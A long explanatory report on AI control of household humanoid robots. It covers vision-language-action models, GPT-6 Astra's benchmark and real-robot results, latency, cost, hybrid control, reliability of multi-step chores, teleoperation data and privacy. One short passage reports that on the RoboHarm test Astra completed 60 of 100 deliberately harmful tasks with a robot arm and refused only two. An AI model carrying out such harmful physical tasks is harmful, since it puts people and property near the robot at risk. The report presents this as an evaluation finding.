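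Reaching for a cup shifts a humanoid's weight, so its software must control more than the gripper's position. Figure's Helix 02 uses layers of software that control both walking and handling objects. According to topicqueue's *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips*, Figure replaced a hand-written balance controller with a learned one in January 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 builds whole-body control into a general VLA. In a demonstration, a humanoid running it walks to a table, picks up a watering can, steps to a shelf and sets the can down, without switching between a walking program and a grasping program. Given a request about a cup, the model would likewise take in images and words and output movements for the whole body. These are the makers' own demonstrations, however, and a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed.

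NVIDIA has published success rates for GR00T N1.6, part of its GR00T family of VLAs for humanoids, on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark that uses a single arm. It lists 42 successes in 420 trials, 42 in 840 and 6 in 220, or rates of 10%, 5% and about 3%. A model designed for humanoids may be at a disadvantage on a single-arm test, but NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab correlate strongly with rankings on a real-world benchmark.

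VLAs tend to fail when a task differs from their training. As 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) explains, they cope well with rigid objects and fixed routines, because a cup keeps its shape and the robot can predict where to grip it. For a new object, a new room or a longer chain of actions, developers may have to collect more demonstrations and retrain the model. This is a serious limitation for a consumer robot, because every home it enters is new to it.

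### A general-purpose model that places the hands

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The following week, its employee Thijs Simonian posted a video of the model painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The first painting was crooked, but Astra reviewed camera images of each attempt and adjusted the next. Earlier general-purpose models had mostly given instructions to a robotics model, whereas Astra itself chose the brush positions.

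*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou et al., 2026) describes what passes between Astra and a robot. Astra receives the instruction, the camera images, the measured position of the robot's body and a record of what it has done so far. The researchers can add depth measurements or signals from touch sensors. Astra then issues a command for each arm that specifies a shift in meters, a rotation, a gripper setting between 0 and 1, and a limit on how long the controller should keep trying.

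For the cup, Astra might command the right hand to move 8 cm forward and 3 cm down, turn slightly and stay open. The target position is p_goal = p_start + Δp, where p_start is the hand's current position and Δp is the commanded shift. The target orientation is q_goal = Δq ⊗ q_start, where ⊗ combines the commanded rotation Δq with the hand's current orientation q_start. Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles that would put the hand there (inverse kinematics) and moves the arm in small increments. It rejects any command that would exceed a joint's limits. When the arm stops, Astra receives new images and how far the hand ended up from its target. The software doesn't check whether the arm will hit the faucet on the way or whether the fingers have gripped the cup, so Astra has to predict collisions and detect failed grips.

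On a humanoid, the general model sets targets for a whole-body controller, which adjusts the robot's balance many times a second. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a real Unitree G1 this way. Astra set the arm positions, opened and closed the hands, and sent the walking speed and direction to Unitree's own controller.

Robots perform worse when the general model does more of the low-level work. In one simulated test by Cai and colleagues, Astra succeeded in 15.6% of trials when it chose hand positions and 9.7% when it chose joint angles. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller. When Astra took over a four-legged robot's walking, which needs 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five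 seconds, according to 机器之心.

### How Astra performs in simulation

Cai and colleagues ran the broadest evaluation of GPT-6 Astra so far, covering twelve benchmarks. They gave it two advantages. Before each test, Astra could study demonstrations of the task, where these existed, and write notes, reference movements and small programs for later use. This in-context learning leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers also allowed up to ten times the normal number of steps on most benchmarks, so Astra had time to detect a failed action and try again.

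The table gives success rates for seven of the twelve. Earlier systems had the normal number of steps.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Astra, normal steps | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | Walks and handles objects as a humanoid | 92.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| DexJoCo | Uses dexterous hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboDojo | Handles objects with two arms | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
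| RoboLab | Handles objects with one arm, no demonstrations | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| Bench2Dex | Uses two dexterous hands together | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR | Carries out long household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | — |
| LHPR-VLN | Follows long navigation instructions | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

Astra's near-perfect result on SIMPLE is less impressive given that a specialized model had already reached 92.5%. Demonstrations also raised Astra's success on four of the SIMPLE tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, and a household will rarely have demonstrations of its own chores. On RoboDojo, Astra beat the best earlier system only with the extra steps, and did slightly worse than that system with the normal number.

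Two other teams found about the same success rate on RoboDojo. Zhou and colleagues measured 26.9%, and Galbot got 26% on ten of the RoboDojo tasks. Cai and colleagues got 15.6% without demonstrations. The teams used different interfaces, but Astra working alone at the normal pace probably succeeds in between a sixth and a third of these tasks.

BEHAVIOR comes closest of the benchmarks to testing whether a robot can do chores, because its activities have many stages and take place in a simulated home. Astra's 37% success rate is more than double the previous best, but it still fails almost two-thirds of the time. The failures in the study suggest why long tasks are hard. After putting away a laptop and headphones, Astra went back to straighten an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. In another task, Astra was supposed to hang mugs on pegs. One mug's handle overlapped with a peg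 in the camera image, so Astra treated the mug as hung, and it ended up on the table.

Cai and colleagues then built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running while the model computes. They gave Astra no demonstrations and phrased requests as a resident would. Astra opened the refrigerator to store milk, moved on to some fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also kept pushing the handle of a running tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed. Cai and colleagues describe only a few such runs, which don't establish how often Astra fails. The runs are still informative because putting a cup in a sink requires the same awareness of the surroundings.

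Tests on simulated humanoids suggest that the hands are the weaker part. In the Galbot evaluation, Astra beat published results from methods that learn by trial and error on 13 of the 30 tasks in HumanoidBench, which combines walking with handling objects. Astra's results were partly due to the pretrained whole-body controllers it used. When Astra had to generate detailed body movements for an obstacle course, it failed to reach the goal in all five attempts, although its stability improved.

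Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers newer models. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, practiced each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. The testers then scored it on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus.

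Every model could walk the G1 to its goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models to put a dish into a dishwasher rack, only five succeeded, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The cup request is much more like the dishwasher task than the piano one, though putting a cup in a sink is easier than putting a dish in a rack. On its own, the overall success rate of 61% is a misleading measure of how useful the robot would be at home.

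### How Astra performs on real robots

Cai and colleagues also connected GPT-6 Astra to eight real robot configurations, from single arms to the G1, without demonstrations. A person wrote a description of each robot and sometimes added guidance on the task, and an operator kept a hand on the emergency stop. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials and folded cloth in two of four trials on one of the arms. It completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread across three robots. On the G1, it picked up an object and dropped it in the right place in two of three trials.

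These samples are small, but the contrast between placing and inserting also appears elsewhere. 机器之心 reports a test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Zhou and colleagues found an overall success rate of 40% in real tasks, some of which had tight geometric constraints, and 11.1% in simulated tasks that required exact alignment and coordinated turning.

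Some of the failures happened because the cameras didn't show what the model needed to see. Cai and colleagues asked Astra to put a flower into a vase. On a robot with one arm, the wrist camera didn't show the vase's opening, and the flower fell beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. A VLA would be unlikely to learn this from demonstrations, because human operators usually watch the scene directly and have no reason to move a camera.

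The best measure of recent progress on a real robot is Ember-0, a benchmark from XDOF, which supplies equipment and services to robot developers. Each model attempts 16 tasks on a two-armed robot, 30 times each, for a total of 480 trials. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With that many trials, chance would account for only a few percentage points of the difference.

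The biggest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, which rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt on Ember-0. Models had failed at the shirt in all 143 earlier attempts. Cloth is difficult because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it, so the model has to find the corners and folds again. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its benchmark soon.

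Robots' Last Exam, a harder test that appeared a week later, uses scenes from real jobs, such as making milk tea, preparing coffee and working a cash register. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). This is compatible with the Ember-0 result if each job requires several actions in a row. A robot with an independent 41% chance of success on each of five actions would complete all five about 1% of the time. Household chores also require several actions in a row, so doubling the success rate on single actions can leave a robot almost as unhelpful as before.

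A language model can correctly interpret a harmful request and still carry it out. Cai and colleagues cite a test called RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful tasks with a robot arm and refused only two.

### Delay and cost

On Ember-0, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 15 seconds to produce each prediction, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 10.1. If putting a cup in the sink took 30 predictions, the newer model would need about five minutes for the predictions alone. The delay also makes precise contact harder, because a robot waiting for its next command can't correct a slipping grip. The Ember-0 robots had no sense of touch to detect the slip.

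The delay is longer when the model has to specify more detail. In Galbot's obstacle-course test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The robot stayed upright between calls only because the researchers paused the simulated physics.

Pausing the simulation while Astra computes makes the results look more practical than they are. Cai and colleagues report that the normal step limits on RoboDojo correspond to 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, which Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute. With the extended limit, an episode took more than three hours on average. The real G1 spent about 90% of each run waiting for Astra, and one handling task took over an hour.

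A real kitchen also changes during the wait. In the simulated apartment, Astra correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the egg was charred by the time Astra acted. Real robots wear and heat up too. One robot's finger joint reached 62 °C during repeated grasps, interrupting the attempt, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. A household robot therefore can't simply take ten times as many steps to reach the success rates in the table.

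Providers charge for language models by the token, a small piece of the text or image data that a model processes. Most of the tokens in these tests were repeated input, which providers sell at a discount, so Cai and colleagues estimate a price of about $1 per million tokens. One episode took about a million tokens and close to an hour on a tabletop benchmark that Astra nearly always passes, and nine million tokens and nearly two hours on a version with longer tasks.

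Harder tasks cost more. Galbot's 50 RoboDojo trials with Astra in direct control used 1.132 billion tokens, or 22.6 million each. At the same rate, each trial would cost about $23, and most of them failed. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for its remotely operated humanoid housekeeper, so a human operator is still much better value.

Astra is also far too large to run on a robot's own computer, so it has to work through an internet connection. If the connection drops while the robot is holding a cup, the robot needs some way to stop safely or, preferably, finish what it is doing.

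### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Hybrid control is meant to avoid the delay by combining a fast VLA, which proposes movements, with a slow general-purpose model, which checks and corrects them. In Galbot's version, π0.5 proposed 50 steps, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 or replaced them with a short correction. On the cup request, π0.5 might reach for the nearest cup, and Astra would redirect the hand if the owner had meant another one.

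| Galbot's test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, success rate | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, success rate | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with dexterous hands, score out of 100 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

The RoboDojo figure for π0.5 comes from published results that Galbot reweighted to match its selection of tasks. The hybrid did best where coordination and contact mattered. On folding clothes it scored 100 out of 100, against 40 for Astra alone. On the RoboLab tasks, which were mostly picking up the right object and putting it somewhere, the VLA's suggestions were often poor, and Astra did slightly better without them. (Cai and colleagues' much lower figure for RoboLab suggests that Galbot's ten tasks were among the easier ones.)

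With dexterous hands, Astra did worse than the VLA when it worked alone but improved the result when it supervised the VLA. Alone, it often failed to grip an object because closing all the fingers at once pushed the object away. As a supervisor, it sent the hand back to objects that the VLA had missed or dropped, and it made only 12% of the movements. Astra may therefore be able to contribute a lot by intervening at the right moments, without learning every finger movement.

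This arrangement depends on Astra checking the movements that π0.5 proposes. Cai and colleagues tried a version in which Astra only set intermediate goals and π0.5 carried them out without review, much as SayCan's language model handed over to trained skills. This version succeeded in 5.8% of RoboDojo trials, slightly less than the 6.9% for π0.5 alone. When Astra reviewed the proposed movements four at a time, success rose to 25.8%. When Astra also had demonstrations to study, success rose to 54.2% within the normal number of steps, compared with 27.6% for Astra alone with demonstrations.

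A hybrid can still be expensive and slow, because Astra may review many proposals and change few of them. Galbot's hybrid used 12.5 million tokens per RoboDojo trial, about half as many as direct control, but Cai and colleagues' best hybrid used 19.3 million, apparently also per trial. A product would need to limit the general model's checks to times when something seems to have gone wrong. That would require a reliable signal of failure, and Astra is bad at recognizing failure.

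### Will general models replace specialized ones?

Robotics companies have reason to worry about Astra because they have raised money on the assumption that general-purpose models couldn't easily take over robot control. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports that one person in the industry said many founders were panicking, and another expected investors to change how they value such companies. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, wrote that switching his laboratory's robot software to Astra had raised its scores on all benchmarks to about 99% overnight. Such scores depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, as the results on BEHAVIOR and on real robots show.

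Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, is more optimistic than most. He said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing enough in AI, and that robots might tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He also predicted that GPT-7, which he expects in 2027, might solve robot control completely. Unitree is best known for its robot bodies, which would become more valuable if any company's model could control them well, so Wang has less to lose if GPT-7 succeeds than a company whose main product is a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

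The technical argument for replacement is that a general model already understands requests, recognizes objects and can recover from mistakes in ways nobody demonstrated to it. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could reason well and produce good movements. The rise from 19.6% to 41.2% on Ember-0 supports this view, because it came from a new version of a general-purpose model and took only two months.

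Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, disagrees that Astra will take over everything. He argues that it is too slow and doesn't react to sudden changes, and that a robot would probably still need a small model on board in case the internet fails. A faster successor to Astra would weaken these objections. But a robot that has to catch a slipping cup can't wait one second for an answer from a data center, so something fast will have to run locally, whichever company makes the larger model.

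Specialized models are improving as well. In October the startup Dream Labs released Dream-1, which predicts both how a scene will change and the movements that would cause the change. Dream Labs says in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that the model can control two-armed robots from $3 an hour, with no training on either the robots or the tasks. These claims come from the seller, but if they are true, specialized models will lose much of their disadvantage in unfamiliar homes. Astra can cost less on easy tasks, at about $1 an hour, but the robot stands still for most of that hour.

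A hybrid seems the most likely design for a home robot over the next few years, because it did better than either model alone on the tasks most like housework. It could still come to rely more on the general model. The two kinds of model also help each other during development. One researcher gave Astra recordings of a real robot from several cameras, and it rebuilt the scene as a simulation that could be used to train other software. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra widely to create such simulations and training data. A small VLA trained on them could improve as general models improve and still run fast enough on the robot itself to keep hold of a cup.

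## How reliably robots do chores in real homes

A robot that can put one cup in the sink may still be unable to clear a table, because that takes dozens of actions in a row and one mistake can spoil the job. Makers therefore have to solve the problem of reliability separately from the problem of control.

### Why success on single actions does not finish a chore

Suppose clearing a table takes 30 steps, such as gripping a plate, carrying it and letting go. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the robot can't correct mistakes, it clears the table with probability p^30. That is about 55% if p is 98%, and about 97% if p is 99.9%. To finish 95% of the time, the standard in Manifold's household-robot market, the robot could average no more than one mistake in almost 600 steps.

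Published results for single actions are well short of that. In the test that 机器之心 reported, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. At 95% per step, a robot would complete 30 placements in a row about 21% of the time. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A robot with a true rate of 80% would get at least 19 of 20 right about 7% of the time, but it would almost never complete 30 steps in a row. A robot with a true rate of 99% would miss at least once in 20 attempts about 18% of the time, and it would complete 30 steps about three times in four.

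People also fumble plates, but they still finish clearing up because they notice and try again. Let c be the share of mistakes that a robot notices and can undo. If the robot gets one more try after each such mistake, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)cp. The table shows the chance of finishing all 30 steps.

| Success per step | No recovery | Half of mistakes repairable | 90% of mistakes repairable |
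|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 18% | 56% |
| 98% | 55% | 74% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

A robot that fails at one step in ten but repairs most of its mistakes does about as well as one that fails at one step in fifty and repairs nothing. Developers may therefore gain more from teaching a robot to notice a dropped fork than from making it drop fewer forks. Retries after the first add little. If a robot succeeds at 98% of steps and 90% of its mistakes are repairable, going from one retry to unlimited retries raises its chance of finishing only from 93% to 94%, because the other mistakes can't be repaired.

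Current models are poor at noticing mistakes. In the simulated apartment that Cai and colleagues built, GPT-6 Astra attended to the object in its hand and lost track of the rest of the home. The formula also assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first. If the robot fails to open a drawer because it can't grip the handle, the second try will probably fail for the same reason.

Some mistakes can't be repaired. A robot can pick up a dropped spoon, but it can't put a broken glass back together, and juice that has soaked into a rug may leave a stain however well the robot wipes. Broken glass also creates a harder chore, since someone has to find the splinters. A robot that handles 20 glasses a day and breaks one in a thousand will break about seven a year, at the same 99.9% success rate that looked excellent for clearing a table. A maker could tell the robot to leave glassware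 alone, but the robot would then do fewer chores.

### π0.5 and π0.7 in unfamiliar rooms

Physical Intelligence ran the most careful tests in unfamiliar homes, using its VLAs to control robot arms with simple two-jaw grippers, mounted on wheels or fixed stands. The first VLA it tested this way was π0.5, which Galbot later paired with Astra. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the model on two types of wheeled, two-armed robot in three real homes that were not in the training data.

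The model was trained on about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in 104 locations, along with much more data from other robots and from the web. The training data showed robots putting dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets, so the tasks were familiar, but the rooms, furniture and objects were new. The robot received a simple request, worked out the steps itself and spent about two to five minutes on each job.

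Black and colleagues ran ten trials of each task in each home and report that the robots succeeded consistently, but their scores measure progress through a task. Putting four dishes in a sink, for example, is worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for placing it. A robot that leaves one dish on the counter still gets at least 75%. The researchers also removed canceled trials, including some that ended because the robot broke down. Both choices are reasonable for comparing models, but an owner would count an unfinished task or a breakdown as a failure.

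The study also found that the model did better in unfamiliar mock homes as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. With all 104, it did about as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves. This suggests that a maker doesn't have to collect data in each customer's home. It also means that many of the remaining mistakes would have happened in a familiar home too. The robot sometimes couldn't open a stiff cabinet, blocked its camera's view of a spill with its arm, or opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

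The robot did slightly worse when a human expert chose each step than when π0.5 chose it, so planning wasn't the main obstacle.

A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) reported how often its model completed tasks. The success rate was often above 90% on tasks from the model's training data, such as folding laundry and making espresso. It was 60% to 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. A household robot that did five chores a day would fail at one about every other day with a 90% success rate, and at one or two a day with a rate of 60% to 80%.

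The researchers tested π0.7 in new places, using 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms. Each scenario had three to six instructions in a row. The high success rate they report is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed correctly. If a robot follows 90% of instructions correctly, it will get through a sequence of six without a mistake only about 53% of the time.

The shirt-folding test shows that much of the problem lies outside the AI. Physical Intelligence had collected no laundry data on the two large industrial arms it used, yet its π0.7 model folded shirts with them in 80% of trials. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. They knew how to fold a shirt but still failed about one time in five, so the arms, grippers and remote controls must have caused many of the failures, and better AI alone might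 not remove them.

Asking π0.7 to do a task didn't work when the task was both new and long, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person could talk the robot through it, with instructions like "open the air fryer". After the researchers trained a planning model on those instructions, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a person's help. This could be a practical way for owners to teach a robot about their own kitchens, if the maker automates the retraining.

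Ai and colleagues admit they can't always tell which tasks are new, because such a large data set may contain similar ones. The 60% to 80% range may therefore be a little too high for an unfamiliar home.

### A humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. The team, from Caltech and Stanford, connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 without using a vision-language-action (VLA) model. As in SayCan, the language model chooses from a set of ready-made skills. HomeBody has five: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of the drawer.

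HomeBody gives Astra a memory of the room. The robot first explores the kitchen with cameras and a laser scanner while Astra chooses where the robot looks. Astra then uses the recordings to build a three-dimensional simulation of the kitchen, which it can later check for places out of the robot's view. This addresses the weakness that Cai and colleagues found in the simulated apartment. After the robot performs each skill, Astra receives the result and can try again or change the plan.

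In one demonstration, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away cartons that had gone bad. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. Astra found the right drawer in its stored images. The robot hooked the handle with its right hand, walked backward to open the drawer, handed over the medicine and used its left hand to throw out a carton.

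This is closer to a humanoid that can do chores than anything the simulated benchmarks can show, because the request was vague and the object was out of sight. But the evidence is only two tasks on video, and the work was slow. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the team heavily sped up the videos and that the robot did none of the rummaging that ordinary tidying involves. The clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer plays at 14 times normal speed before slowing to four times.

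Legs probably make reliability harder to achieve than the Physical Intelligence results suggest. When a humanoid reaches forward, its whole-body controller's balance corrections can move the hand away from the position the model commanded. In *HWAM*, Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared recordings from several robots and found larger gaps between commanded and actual joint positions in humanoids that moved around than in fixed two-armed robots. They trained a model to predict the body's real response along with each command. With this model, a full-sized humanoid called OLI picked up candy in 70.6% of trials, against 43.3% with a competing model. That is a large improvement, but the robot still failed more than a quarter of the time.

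### Where the 12% figure comes from

The widely repeated statistic that robots "succeed in only 12% of real household tasks" comes from the highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by the university's institute for human-centered AI. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples, so a reader could easily think researchers tested the robots in people's houses.

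The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was a competition in simulated homes, with no physical robots. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of the tasks in full and scored about 26% with credit for partly finished ones. The challenge draws on a benchmark of 1,000 activities, which its designers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to help with.

Partial credit was a poor guide to how many tasks a team finished. The second-placed team scored 25% with partial credit and the third-placed team 16%, yet they fully completed almost the same share of tasks, 11.4% and 10.8%. The second-placed team's robots were evidently better at getting partway through jobs, which is of limited use to someone who needs the whole chore done.

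The figure was also out of date within a year. Astra scored 37% on BEHAVIOR in October 2026, about three times as high, although this was a separate evaluation whose conditions may have differed. The table lists the main results.

| System and date | Setting | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR Challenge winner, 2025 | Simulated homes | Whole household activity | 12.4% |
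| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Simulated homes | Whole household activity | 37% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Real arms with grippers | Task from the training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Real arms with grippers | New task, or new pairing of task and robot | 60–80% |
| HWAM, October 2026 | Real humanoid | Picking up candy | 70.6% |

No row in the table shows how often a humanoid finishes ordinary chores in homes it has never seen, which is what a buyer would want to know. Results from long activities in simulation suggest a success rate well under half. Results from shorter tasks with real arms suggest a higher rate, but those robots don't have to balance. A humanoid sold today would probably need a person to step in on most long chores.

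### What NEO does without an operator

There is very little evidence of what 1X's NEO can do alone. An operator did every chore in the *Wall Street Journal*'s test, and no outside tester seems to have measured how often NEO succeeds at the simple jobs 1X promises from the first day, such as turning off lights. Early customers can't provide much evidence either, because probably few or none of them have a NEO yet.

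1X can truthfully advertise some autonomy from the start while its employees do most of the work that buyers want done, because robots handle short chores more reliably than long ones. Turning off a light takes only a few steps, and the robot can press the switch again if it misses. A load of laundry takes dozens of steps and involves handling soft objects.

Videos don't help much either. On October 28, 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers for any statement about whether the robot was acting by itself. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as showing the robot acting by itself. One from AgiBot was partly labeled, five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label, and one from 1X had no captions to check. 1X's own post of the NEO launch video on X got more than 69 million impressions, and its text had no label. These labels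 are only the makers' claims, and a video without one may still show a robot acting by itself.

### How remote operators help a robot become autonomous

Teleoperation lets a company sell a robot before the AI is ready, and it produces the recordings the company needs to train the AI to replace its operators.

While an operator guides a robot through folding a shirt, the robot can record its camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands. Developers then train a model to produce the same commands from the same images and a request such as "fold the shirt", and send the improved model to every robot. The next time, a robot may fold the shirt itself, and the operator has to take over only when it gets stuck.

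Those takeovers are especially useful because they show how to recover from a mistake, such as when the sleeve has slipped out of the gripper. Clean demonstrations rarely include such recoveries. As the first table shows, learning to recover can raise the success rate of a whole chore more than learning to make slightly fewer mistakes. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on takeovers of this kind and on failed attempts.

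Copying failures would normally make a model worse, so the researchers labeled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they ran the model, they asked for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, the model trained with labels kept improving as they added poorer recordings, but without labels it could get worse. A company that records in customers' homes will collect many hurried or clumsy sessions, so it needs a method like this to use them all.

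Customers' homes also supply variety. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Companies can collect many hours of data quickly without selling robots. According to Stanford HAI, the Chinese company AgiBot runs about 100 teleoperated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day. At full use, that fleet would match π0.5's 400 hours of data in less than six hours, but it would need a great many rooms to match the variety of a thousand households. If 1,000 NEO owners each booked one hour of help a week, 1X would get 1,000 hours of data a week from almost ten times as many places as π0.5 trained in.

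This gives 1X a good reason to deliver robots early, even if it has to pay operators, but it doesn't guarantee that the operators will become unnecessary. An operator working through cameras may fail too, as the teleoperators did with one shirt in five, and the model can learn only from what the operators manage to do. Some chores may also be so rare, or vary so much between homes, that a person has to help for years. The plan is working if the share of robots' working time that needs an operator falls steadily, and 1X could show this by publishing the share each quarter.

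### What the recordings cost in privacy

The recordings are both valuable and sensitive because they show real homes. 1X's safeguards limit when an operator can look and which rooms the robot may enter. Blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the counter, labels on medicine bottles or the layout of the house. Guests and children may also appear in the recordings without having agreed to be recorded.

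The recordings can also outlast the session. If a company has already trained a model on video of a family's kitchen, deleting the video doesn't remove what the model learned. That matters more if the model learned something that identifies the family than if it learned how to grip a mug. Buyers should therefore ask whether they can have a chore done remotely without letting 1X train on the recording, especially since a company that needs the data has little reason to make refusing easy.

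Autonomy would keep unfamiliar operators out of the home, but some privacy risk would remain. A robot that relies on a model like Astra has to send camera images to a data center each time the model makes a decision. HomeBody works well partly because it keeps a detailed map of the kitchen, including which drawer holds the medicine. A robot with no operator could therefore store more about a home than an operator would remember, and that information could leave the home unless the maker keeps both the map and the model on the robot.

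### What would show that a robot can do chores

Robots often master single tasks faster than people expect. Benjie Holson, who proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday challenges, expected the most difficult ones to take a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that robots had met almost all of them within three months. This progress shows that robots can do the tasks, but not how often they would need help during a month in someone's house.

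A better measure is the number of working hours between human interventions. Mistakes that the robot fixes by itself don't count. Suppose the 30-step chore of clearing the table takes half an hour and a person helps after every mistake. A robot that gets 98% of steps right would need help about every 50 minutes. At 99.9%, it would need help about every 17 hours. An owner who uses the robot two hours a day and accepts one interruption every two weeks needs 28 hours between interventions, which allows about one unrepaired mistake per 1,700 steps.

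A company could inflate this number by counting hours when the robot is standing still, giving it only easy chores, or excluding times when the owner helped and no operator was involved. It should therefore count only working time, list the chores and include help from anyone. It should also report breakages separately, because a robot that never asks for help may be failing to notice what it has knocked over. ResponsibleRobotBench, an existing test with electrical, fire and other hazards, counts a task as a success only if the robot completes it safely. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored highest at 64%, according to Stanford HAI.

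The number of homes in a test matters as much as the number of hours. If a robot can't do its chores in one home out of ten, perhaps because of dark floors or narrow doors, a test in three homes would miss the problem about 73% of the time, and a test in 30 homes about 4% of the time. A convincing trial might run robots for two hours a day in 100 homes for a month. That would yield 6,000 working hours, enough to show how well the robots perform both on average and in the worst homes.

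Simulation can supply variety more cheaply. Nasiriany et al. (2026) argue that robotics lacks a large, repeatable test of everyday tasks, so they built RoboCasa365, which has 365 tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. Such a test could rule out weak models before they break things in someone's home. It couldn't replace a trial in real homes, where lenses get greasy, joints wear out and people move things.

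No maker of home humanoids appears to publish how many hours its robots run between human interventions. The nearest public record is from a BMW plant, where Stanford HAI reports that Figure's robot worked for 11 months, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. Stanford HAI does not say how often a person stepped in, and it notes that humanoid companies mostly describe intended uses rather than publish verified operating data. 1X is well placed to publish intervention data because it arranges the remote sessions itself and could count them.

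## Hands, batteries and safety around people

A household robot needs hands that can withstand greasy water every day for years, a battery that lasts through the chores and the ability to walk safely past a crawling baby. A demonstration of a few minutes reveals little about these abilities, because its organizers can charge the robot beforehand, replace a worn finger afterwards and keep the audience at a distance. A better language model would solve only part of the problem, because much of the difficulty lies in the robot's motors, materials and weight.

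### How a robot hand works

The most common robot hand is a gripper with two jaws that open and close. It can pick up a plate, but it can't pull the trigger of a spray bottle it is already holding. Hands with jointed fingers can, though they need many more parts. Each of NEO's hands has 25 degrees of freedom, 22 in the fingers and palm and three at the wrist, according to 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026). The human hand has 27, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026). The second-generation hand of Tesla's Optimus has about 11 and the third-generation hand about 22, according to the fan site TeslaMagz.

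In both robots, motors in the forearm pull tendons that run through the wrist to the fingers, as human forearm muscles do. This keeps the fingers thin and light, so they do less damage when they hit something, but the tendons rub and stretch. Other makers put the motors in the hand itself. One maker's post, *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*, describes a hand with 20 directly driven joints and fingers that come off with a few screws. Replacing one of these fingers is probably easier than replacing a frayed tendon inside a wrist.

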